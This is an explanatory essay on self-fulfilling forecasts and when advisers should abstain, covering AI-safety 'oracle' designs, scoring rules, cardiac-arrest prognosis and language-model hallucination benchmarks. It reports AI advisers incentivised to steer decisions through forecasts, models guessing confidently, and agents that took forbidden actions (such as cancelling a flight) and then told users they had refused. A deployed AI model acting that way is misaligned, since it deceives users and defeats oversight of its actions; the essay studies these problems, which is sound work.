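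An adviser scored on squared error would announce 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. That forecast has an expected loss of 0.13, and 90% of the patients die. Announcing 90% has an expected loss of 0.65, one of the worst available, but 70 more patients in every 100 survive than with a forecast of 70%. If the penalty for abstaining is below 0.13, the adviser stays silent, and 90% still die unless the unit gives extra care to patients without a forecast. Silence is the wrong response to this kind of performativity. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

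*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Simon (1954) replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes. When the announced probability is 0%, the true probability cannot be lower, and when it is 100%, the true probability cannot be higher. If the true probability changes without jumps as the announced one rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. This argument does not apply to the intensive care unit, because its response jumps at 70%.

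A program can still be calibrated across many patients when no single forecast comes true. Suppose it predicts a 70% risk of death for five patients in seven and a 71% risk for the other two. The first group gets ordinary care and 90% of them die, while the second gets extra care and 20% die. Overall, 70% of the patients die, close to the forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions meeting demanding standards of this kind always exist and that a program can find them efficiently. It also warns that they can match the outcomes they cause while explaining none of the variation between people. In the example, extra care for everyone would have cut deaths from 70% to 20%, but the calibrated program prevents most patients from getting it.

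### Forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers use the word *oracle* for a system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. A random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from the users, and only those hidden answers count toward the oracle's score. Because nobody reads the scored answers, the oracle gains nothing by trying to influence anyone.

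In the example with the 30% cut-off, suppose the hospital hides one forecast in 20 from the doctors. They continue treatment for these patients and half recover, so the program's best forecast is a 50% chance of recovery. When the doctors see that forecast, they also continue treatment, and it comes true. In the intensive care unit with the 70% cut-off, the program would forecast a 90% risk of death, the unit would provide extra care, and only 20% of those patients would die. The forecast would be wrong, but it would help the patients by prompting the extra care.

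However, the program predicts outcomes for patients whose doctors see no forecast, and those outcomes may be bad. If doctors usually withdraw treatment when they have no forecast, and only 10% of the patients with hidden forecasts recover, the program forecasts a 10% chance of recovery for everyone. Doctors who would have continued treating some patients then withdraw treatment from them as well. The method removes the adviser's incentive to cause harm, but it can still reproduce the hospital's existing practice of withdrawing treatment.

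Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, discuss how to train such a program and where the method fails. The program learns only from hidden forecasts, which is slow and expensive. If the hospital hides one forecast in 20, it needs 20,000 patients to collect 1,000 that the program can learn from. Users whose forecast is hidden may also rephrase the question, and if they see the second answer, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without a forecast.

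Using several oracles creates a similar problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. In the hospital example, if one program predicts "10%", the doctors withdraw treatment even when the second program's answer is hidden. The second program's best answer is then also "10%", so the forecast is self-fulfilling again.

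Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information an answer can carry. That would help little in the hospital, where a single word could be enough to stop treatment. *Counterfactual Planning* describes a variant that hides answers only in the hypothetical world the program uses for planning. This avoids withholding forecasts from real patients, but the answer then depends on how well the program models what doctors would do without seeing it.

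### A forecast for each action

The doctors in the original example withdraw treatment because the predicted chance of recovery is 10%, but that is the chance of recovery after treatment is withdrawn. An adviser could instead say that 50% of such patients recover with continued treatment and 10% without it. Both figures are correct whatever the doctors decide, and the difference between them is the effect of treatment.

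*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses *conditional forecasts*, which predict the outcome under each possible action. In its Covid-19 example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. Any single probability that officials act on is therefore wrong, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right. The climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have the same form, since they forecast temperatures under different levels of pollution.

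The method requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the action it names. If nurses check patients less often after a pessimistic forecast, fewer patients may recover even though the doctors continue treatment, and the figure of 50% will then be too high. The adviser could add nursing care to the list of actions, but it has to know about every path by which the forecast affects the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when the adviser knows only which factors influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed if and only if the named actions block every such path.

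If these forecasts are scored on accuracy, the adviser can again steer the doctors by giving a false forecast for the action they don't take. Here it could say that 5% of patients recover with continued treatment and 10% without it. The doctors would then withdraw treatment, and the adviser's expected loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.25.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this problem in all cases. Such a rule can fail even for the action taken, because a decision maker might respond to correct forecasts by choosing the action whose result is hardest to predict. They offer two remedies.

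One payment scheme works when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast. The hospital pays mainly for the patient's outcome and adds a small payment for accuracy, which must be smaller than the difference in value between the actions. If a recovery is worth 1, continuing treatment is worth 0.5 and withdrawing it is worth 0.1, a difference of 0.4. Suppose the hospital pays up to 0.3 for accuracy, using the formula 0.3 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest adviser expects 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.73. An adviser whose dishonest forecast leads the hospital to withdraw treatment expects 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.91, or about 0.37. The hospital must know in advance the minimum difference in value between the actions, and if the difference is tiny, the accuracy payment must be too. The forecast for the action not taken can still be wrong.

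The other remedy is to score only the adviser's inaccuracy, (p − q)², and ignore how unpredictable the outcome is. The hospital doesn't know q, but it can estimate the penalty from n similar patients who had the same forecast and treatment. If a share r of them recovered, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance differences between r and q, so a correct forecast has an average penalty of zero. In the original example with a single forecast, both "10%" and "50%" now have an average penalty of zero. This removes the adviser's reason to prefer the worse outcome without giving it a reason to prefer the better one. The method also needs groups of comparable patients, so it cannot score a forecast of a unique event.

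*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making advisers compete, which removes their incentive to steer. Each of these methods requires more of the hospital than ordinary scoring does. But if the forecast affects the outcome only through treatment, an honest conditional forecast is better than no forecast, because it gives the doctors the information they need.

### An interval instead of a single number

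In a June preprint, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking a system what would happen if nobody read its answer. The person asking will read it, so the answer describes a situation that won't occur. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule, so that forecasts can still influence people but the system cannot choose among several self-fulfilling ones.

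A listener who hears a set of probabilities might act as if the system had reported only part of it. Heitzig calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when listeners act on any part of it. Ignoring the answer counts as acting on an empty part, so every such set includes the *baseline*, the probability that results when the system refuses to answer. There may be many strongly self-consistent sets, but Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest one, which the system must report.

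If the answer must be an interval, it is often easy to calculate. In the hospital that adjusts care gradually, suppose 30% of patients recover when the program makes no prediction. If it predicted 30%, 22.5% of patients would recover. If it then predicted 22.5%, about 20.6% would recover, and repeating this leads to 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Heitzig's interval runs from the 30% baseline to this self-fulfilling value, so the program reports "20% to 30%".

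His theorem requires that the true probability change continuously with the forecast and never fall when the forecast rises. It also requires that the reaction to an announced range stay within the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The first two conditions fail in the intensive care unit with the 70% cut-off. There, the same rule gives an interval from 20% to 90%, which is almost no help to doctors deciding whether to provide extra care.

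The 30% cut-off in the original example also creates a jump, but the calculation still gives a clear answer. The table compares Heitzig's interval with the counterfactual oracle's answer for different numbers of doctors who withdraw treatment when they hear nothing.

| Doctors who withdraw treatment after silence | Recovery after silence | Counterfactual oracle's answer | Heitzig's interval | Recovery after either answer |
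|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 in 8 | 35% | 35% | 35% to 50% | 50% |
| 5 in 8 | 25% | 25% | 10% to 25% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Despite Heitzig's objection, the two methods have the same effect on these patients. Both lead to better outcomes than silence in the second row and worse outcomes in the third. Those rows differ only in whether the baseline is above or below 30%, which has nothing to do with what is good for the patients. A correct conditional forecast would lead to 50% recovery in every row, provided the doctors continued treatment because it helps.

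The choice of rule also matters. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the forecasts "10%", "80%" and "90%" would each be self-fulfilling. With a baseline of 40%, the smallest set includes 10% but neither of the optimistic values. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value gives an interval from 10% to 90%. The system has no discretion once the rule is set, so whoever chooses the rule decides whether the founder's forecast includes the optimistic values.

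Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the effect of answers that the system never gives. To calculate the interval, a hospital would have to know how doctors respond to silence and to forecasts they have not yet seen, but its records cover only the forecasts it has announced. The preprint contains proofs and a worked example but no experiment with people.

### When people know that a prediction exists

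Hiding a forecast may not remove its influence, because people may react to knowing it exists. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants.

The experiment was based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always contained $1. They were told that the second contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. They did not see the prediction, but they knew that the contents were already fixed. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only the second. In the comparison groups, a random device determined the contents of the second box. The AI system did not actually make any predictions.

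| Study | Who or what made the prediction | Share who gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random device | 26% |
| 1 | AI | 41% |
| 2 | Random device | 15% |
| 2 | AI, without a conversation | 45% |
| 2 | AI, after a short conversation | 42% |
| 3, imagined everyday choices | No one | 11% |
| 3, imagined everyday choices | AI | 27% |
| 3, imagined everyday choices | Human expert | 37% |

Across the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, average earnings were 10.7% lower if the second box always contained $3 and 42.9% lower if it was always empty.

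One explanation is that participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Some philosophers consider this rational, but with these payments, this reasoning favors taking one box only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in Study 2 estimated, on average, that it was right about 62% of the time. Some may have put it above two-thirds, but those who took one box and those who took two gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain the choice.

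In the fourth study, participants made the choice five times and saw the prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of this group who took only one box fell over the rounds, but was still 31% in the last. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people adapted to its predictions, which never changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think that the AI had improved.

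Participants in these studies knew about a prediction they couldn't see, much like a patient who learns that a hospital is withholding a program's forecast. The comparison is limited because the predictions in the experiments determined how much money people got, while a sealed medical forecast need not affect the patient's care. The stakes were also only a few dollars. Still, if a hospital wants silence to have no effect, making no forecast may be safer than making one and announcing that it is hidden. Human experts' predictions had a larger effect, which suggests that the same applies to doctors who keep their opinions to themselves.

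### Waiting after cardiac arrest

Doctors have long faced the problem in the original example. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after his heart stopped. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. In the United States, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest, occurring in 40–80% of comatose survivors, according to the *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*.

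Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many of these deaths were avoidable. They reviewed 1,431 patients at one centre. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their treatment. Small groups drawn from 38 experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

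| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought the patient had it | All experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The 64% figure therefore includes many patients for whom a single expert saw a very small chance of recovery. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and nobody can check their estimates. The study makes it plausible that some poor prognoses were self-fulfilling, but it doesn't show how many.

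One response is to wait before predicting. According to *The neurological phoenix*, the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) advise doctors to assess a resuscitated patient's prognosis at 72 hours or later, once they have ruled out anything that could distort the tests. Doctors should predict a poor outcome only if at least two indicators agree. If the evidence is unclear, they should classify the outcome as indeterminate and keep observing the patient.

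This is a form of abstention in which treatment continues while more evidence arrives. Elmer and colleagues' data show why the timing matters. A quarter of the patients who woke and survived took more than 91 hours to wake. When doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, they did so within 37 hours in a quarter of cases.

Doctors can keep the family informed while delaying the prognosis. RCEMLearning's *Prognostication Strategy* lists early communication with relatives as a key principle, alongside delay. Doctors can explain that the patient is critically ill without predicting whether they will wake.

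Clinical trials have made the rules more explicit. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial whose protocol strongly discourages making a prognosis before 72 hours in order to limit treatment, and says that doctors should not withdraw life support before then on neurological grounds alone. Under the protocol for *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, a physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis but gives no specific recommendation about withdrawing life support. The treating doctors can still act on a poor prognosis. The protocol also allows earlier withdrawal in some cases, such as when the patient has left instructions against continued treatment or has irreversible failure of several organs.

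Waiting occupies intensive-care beds, prolongs uncertainty for families, and may keep alive some patients who would not have wanted to survive with severe brain damage. Its benefit depends on how often a later prognosis would differ from an early one.

Some evidence suggests that careful late prognoses are rarely self-fulfilling. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on a centre that usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor findings, and the centre found no unexpected late recoveries among those it followed. These patients were not a random sample, and the result provides little evidence about forecasts made on the first day.

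Researchers can also study places where law, culture or religion prevents doctors from withdrawing life support. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* describes this as limiting the bias, but Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in such places may still treat patients less intensively when they expect a poor outcome. The case for declining to predict is therefore strongest in the first three days, when the tests are least reliable and treatment can continue in the meantime, and it weakens once several tests agree.

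## How must an adviser be scored so that it abstains at the right times?

A guideline can tell doctors to wait 72 hours before predicting whether a patient will wake, but most advisers have no such guideline. Their pay, rank or reputation depends on some score, which gives them reasons to answer or to abstain. A good score makes an adviser abstain only when its answer would be too unreliable to use. To set aside the separate problem of self-fulfilling forecasts, we assume that an answer doesn't change the facts, as when the question is somebody's date of birth.

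### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An adviser whose best answer has probability p of being right expects p points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should answer whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

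Two advisers with the same knowledge can get different scores under this rule. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious adviser abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The guesser answers those too, gets 4 right, and scores 64. The guesser ranks higher despite giving its users 36 false answers.

### The penalty that sets a threshold

The usual correction is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering has an expected score of

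p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when p exceeds L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants advisers to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence an answer should need | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Any | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, an adviser who is 80% confident expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one who is 70% confident expects to lose 0.2. The guesser now scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the cautious adviser still scores 60.

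The examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining: 1 point for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) again. Under partial credit, an abstention scores 1 − t less than a right answer, so this is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the same rule, giving 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. It points out that the rule's main limitation is that it provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the adviser knows its own probability of being right. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, an adviser who is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer, expecting to gain 0.2 points, and will lose 0.6 on average.

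### Caution and luck in exams

Some national exams use this kind of scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's AMC tests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE in the United States. Candidates learn from the instructions how wrong answers are marked, so they can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

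The formula assumes that candidates care only about their expected score, but many people are risk-averse. Suppose an exam awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 point for a wrong one. Anna and Beth have the same knowledge, and each has a 60% chance of being right on each of the last ten questions. Anna wants the highest expected score, so she answers all ten and gains 2 points on average. Beth minds losing a point twice as much as she enjoys gaining one, so she answers only if p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. She leaves all ten blank, and her expected score is 2 points lower than Anna's because she is more risk-averse, even though they know the same amount.

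A higher penalty doesn't remove the difference. With a penalty of 3, Anna answers when she is more than 75% confident and Beth when she is more than 86% confident. How much such caution distorts marks in real exams depends on how many candidates are like Beth, and we can't work that out from this calculation.

A pass mark also changes when candidates should answer. Someone who is one point short with one question left should answer it at any level of confidence, because they will fail if they leave it blank. Someone who already has exactly enough points should leave it blank even if they are 90% confident, because the penalty for a wrong answer would put them below the pass mark. The size of that penalty has little influence on either decision.

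Without a penalty, Beth has no reason to hold back, since a guess can't lower her mark, but luck then affects the score more. A candidate who guesses at random on 40 questions with four options each will get 10 right on average, and the number will typically vary by about 3 in either direction. The examiner can reduce the effect of luck by adding a penalty for wrong answers, but the score will then partly measure caution.

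### Double or nothing

Some advisers can't be given negative scores the way exam takers can. On crowdsourcing platforms, employers pay many people small sums online for tasks such as deciding whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. The platforms allow bonuses but not fines. Employers typically pay for each completed task, so workers answer even when they are unsure.

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule for this situation. The employer mixes in some questions whose answers it already knows, and workers can't tell which these are. If there are G of these questions, the bonus starts at a fraction t^G of its maximum. For each of them, a right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/t, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

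With t = 50%, three checked questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. Suppose a worker faces only these three questions and is 90%, 60% and 30% confident in her answers.

| Questions she answers | Bonus if all her answers are right | Chance that they are | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cents | – | 10 cents |
| The 90% one | 20 cents | 90% | 18 cents |
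| The 90% and 60% ones | 40 cents | 54% | 21.6 cents |
| All three | 80 cents | 16.2% | 13 cents |

She does best by answering two questions and skipping the one below 50%. Answering a question multiplies her expected bonus by p/t, which is 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 for the three questions, so she gains from answering only when p is above t.

Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that has the right incentives and meets a condition they call *no free lunch*. Under this condition, a worker receives the minimum payment if she answers at least one checked question and all her answers to checked questions are wrong. The rule takes everything away after a single mistake, even though the condition that leads to it sounds much milder.

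The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly t. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happens on the other questions, so

t × (pay if right) + (1 − t) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

If she gets one question wrong and skips the other two, the condition makes her bonus zero. The right-hand side of the equation for either skipped question is then zero. Bonuses can't be negative, so her bonus must also be zero if she answers that question, right or wrong. The same step applies to the remaining question, so one wrong answer always cancels the whole bonus. "Pay if wrong" in the equation is therefore zero, and if she makes no mistakes, each right answer must multiply the bonus by 1/t.

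A gentler rule that adds up separate payments for each question can also give the right incentives, but it pays more to people who make no effort. With the same 80-cent maximum, such a rule could pay 26.7 cents for a right answer, 13.3 for a skipped one and nothing for a wrong one. Someone who skipped everything would earn 40 cents, as would someone who answered yes-or-no questions at random, on average. Under the multiplying rule, both would earn 10 cents.

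The employer can't reduce that last 10 cents to zero. Shah and Zhou prove that if skipping every question also earns the minimum payment, a worker who knows nothing has no incentive to skip them all under any payment rule, because guessing can't earn less and might earn more. A scoring rule must therefore give an adviser some reward for abstaining, even when it knows nothing useful.

Under this rule, competent people who answer many checked questions can easily lose the whole bonus. A worker who is 95% sure of each of ten answers has a 40% chance of losing it. A risk-averse worker should also abstain more often. If she values money by its square root, as the farmers valued their corn, she should answer only when p exceeds √t, which raises her threshold from 50% to 71% when t = 50%. Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their earnings soon average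 out. This is reasonable for tasks worth a few tens of cents, but not for an exam that a student takes once.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, in nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed payment per right answer and could not skip, 35 could skip under the multiplying rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Of the answers given, a much smaller share were wrong under the multiplying rule than under the fixed payment, at a similar total cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, they also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers. The votes were usually more accurate when workers could skip, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more.

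Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary, since workers encountered the rule only briefly and for little pay. The comparison also introduced the option to skip and the new way of paying together, so it can't show whether the multiplying rule was necessary or whether an "I'm not sure" button alone would have been enough.

Paying people to abstain can also waste money. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, assume that an "unsure" costs the employer as much as an answer. Ignoring constants, the number of workers needed for a reliable majority vote grows with 1/(2m − 1)², where m is their average accuracy. If the only workers who answer are the share s with an accuracy of at least c, the number grows with 1/[s(2c − 1)²].

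Suppose a fifth of workers are at least 80% accurate, while the average is 55%. The two expressions are 100 without the "unsure" option and about 14 with it, so the employer saves money even though four in five workers give no answer. But if the average is already 75% and a fifth of workers reach 90%, they are 4 and about 8, and the option probably won't save money. This assumes the employer can identify the accurate workers. With a real "unsure" button, the saving also depends on how closely workers' confidence matches their accuracy.

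### How benchmarks reward guessing by language models

Developers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, on standard tests called *benchmarks*. Kalai and colleagues argue that models *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods, partly because of how these tests are scored. In May 2025, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

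"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows how both training and benchmarks lead models to guess. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but the benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that abstains when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

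One proposal is to state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each question in existing benchmarks. One model can then be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is hidden, different models will do well on different tests, depending on which penalty they suit.

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets over three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

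They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they disagreed, the model abstained. The method reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the reward for abstaining, the method improved the score at every threshold tested. (With a threshold of zero, where abstaining earned nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

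Without the method, all four models were overconfident. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, each scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. The experiment shows that changing the scoring can reverse whether a useful safeguard appears to help or hurt, but not that developers would build different models if benchmarks changed, which the proposal depends on.

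*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but suggests that benchmarks are only part of the problem, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train language models using *reward models*, which are programs trained on people's ratings of answers. If a reward model learns the raters' preference, training will still favor confident guesses even after every benchmark has added a penalty.

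### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The proposal also assumes that a model will use the threshold it receives. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models from the OLMo, Tulu and SmolLM families. Some prompts stated the threshold and the credit for abstaining. Some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

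| Threshold in the prompt | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed how often the models abstained, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the models abstain slightly less often, when it should have made them abstain more. A high rate of abstention is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the penalty.

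The models barely responded to the threshold even when they were told how likely they were to be right. Moon showed them their own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Their response to the threshold averaged 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

These results come from models much smaller than the leading ones. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds, but not enough. Larger models can also abstain too much. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

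It is still uncertain whether training can solve the problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Such rewards teach a model to abstain more, but not necessarily to adjust to a threshold. Moon trained one small model on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a request to keep replies short, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, compared with about 5% without the request.

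*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures to training methods that lost track of the target and used rewards of unstable size. It reports that a corrected method gives fine control over abstention across several benchmarks and model sizes. Moon's attempt used a different training method on a single model, so it doesn't refute this claim. A convincing test would give models trained with the corrected method thresholds and wordings absent from their training.

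Alternatively, a separate program can estimate the probability that the model's answer is correct and withhold the answer if the estimate is below the threshold. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises, but how well the program separates right answers from wrong ones still depends on its estimates. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than always abstaining.

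### Programs that act

A user can check a wrong answer, but some programs, called *agents*, act for the user. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

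An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random can't earn more than 25%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

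The top two models have almost the same score but opposite weaknesses, which a single accuracy figure would not show. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5% on the pairs, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. The models did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when their evidence conflicted.

The models were no better at abstaining when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and on 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for abstention, the model took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had refused.

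Better performance on ordinary tasks didn't lead to better abstention. Within each model, success at acting on one task of a pair was nearly unrelated to success at abstaining on the other. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models improved on the pairs by abstaining better, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. One would expect this pattern if developers optimize for benchmarks that count only completed tasks, but the test can't establish the cause. Each model attempted each task only once, and the test included no models later than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

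### Answering only the easy questions

Rewarding silence too much has the opposite effect and makes an adviser abstain too often. If people judge an adviser by its accuracy on the questions it answers, it can raise its expected accuracy by dropping the question it is least sure of, then the next, until it answers only the one it is surest of. Suppose an adviser's confidence on four questions is 99%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and these figures match its chances of being right. Its expected accuracy is about 82% if it answers all four questions and 99% if it answers only the first.

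| Questions answered | Expected number right | Accuracy on those answered | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surest one | 0.99 | 99% | 0.96 |
| The surest two | 1.89 | 94.5% | 1.56 |
| The surest three | 2.69 | 89.7% | 1.76 |
| All four | 3.29 | 82.3% | 1.16 |

An adviser should answer all four questions to get the most answers right, but only one to get the highest accuracy. With a penalty of 3, it should answer the three questions on which its confidence is above 75%.

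Moon's results contain a real example. At a threshold of 50%, the models with the extra line in their prompt answered 7% of questions and were right on 82% of those. With a threshold applied outside the model, they answered 46% and were right on 71%. The 7% policy looks more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 it earned about 5 points per 100 questions, compared with 18 for the other. (Moon calibrated the outside threshold on the same questions, which made its task easier than it would be in practice.)

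One remedy is a *coverage requirement*, a minimum share of cases that the adviser must answer. In the table, a 75% requirement would produce three answers, as the penalty does. But the right share depends on how hard the cases are. If the adviser's confidence on the next four questions is 99%, 70%, 60% and 55%, the requirement forces it to answer two on which it expects to lose points. If its confidence is 99%, 97%, 95% and 93%, the requirement lets it skip one that it should answer. A requirement also doesn't control who goes without an answer, so an adviser could meet a 90% target for a whole hospital while abstaining on every patient with a rare disease.

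Giving abstention its own score, as the penalty formula does, adapts better to the difficulty of the cases. It works only if the examiner chooses the questions and adds up the points over all of them, including those the adviser skipped. An adviser that could choose its own questions would choose easy ones. For the same reason, comparing two advisers on different cases is misleading even if neither ever abstains. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of about 0.05 on events with a probability of 95%, and 0.24 on events with a probability of 60%.

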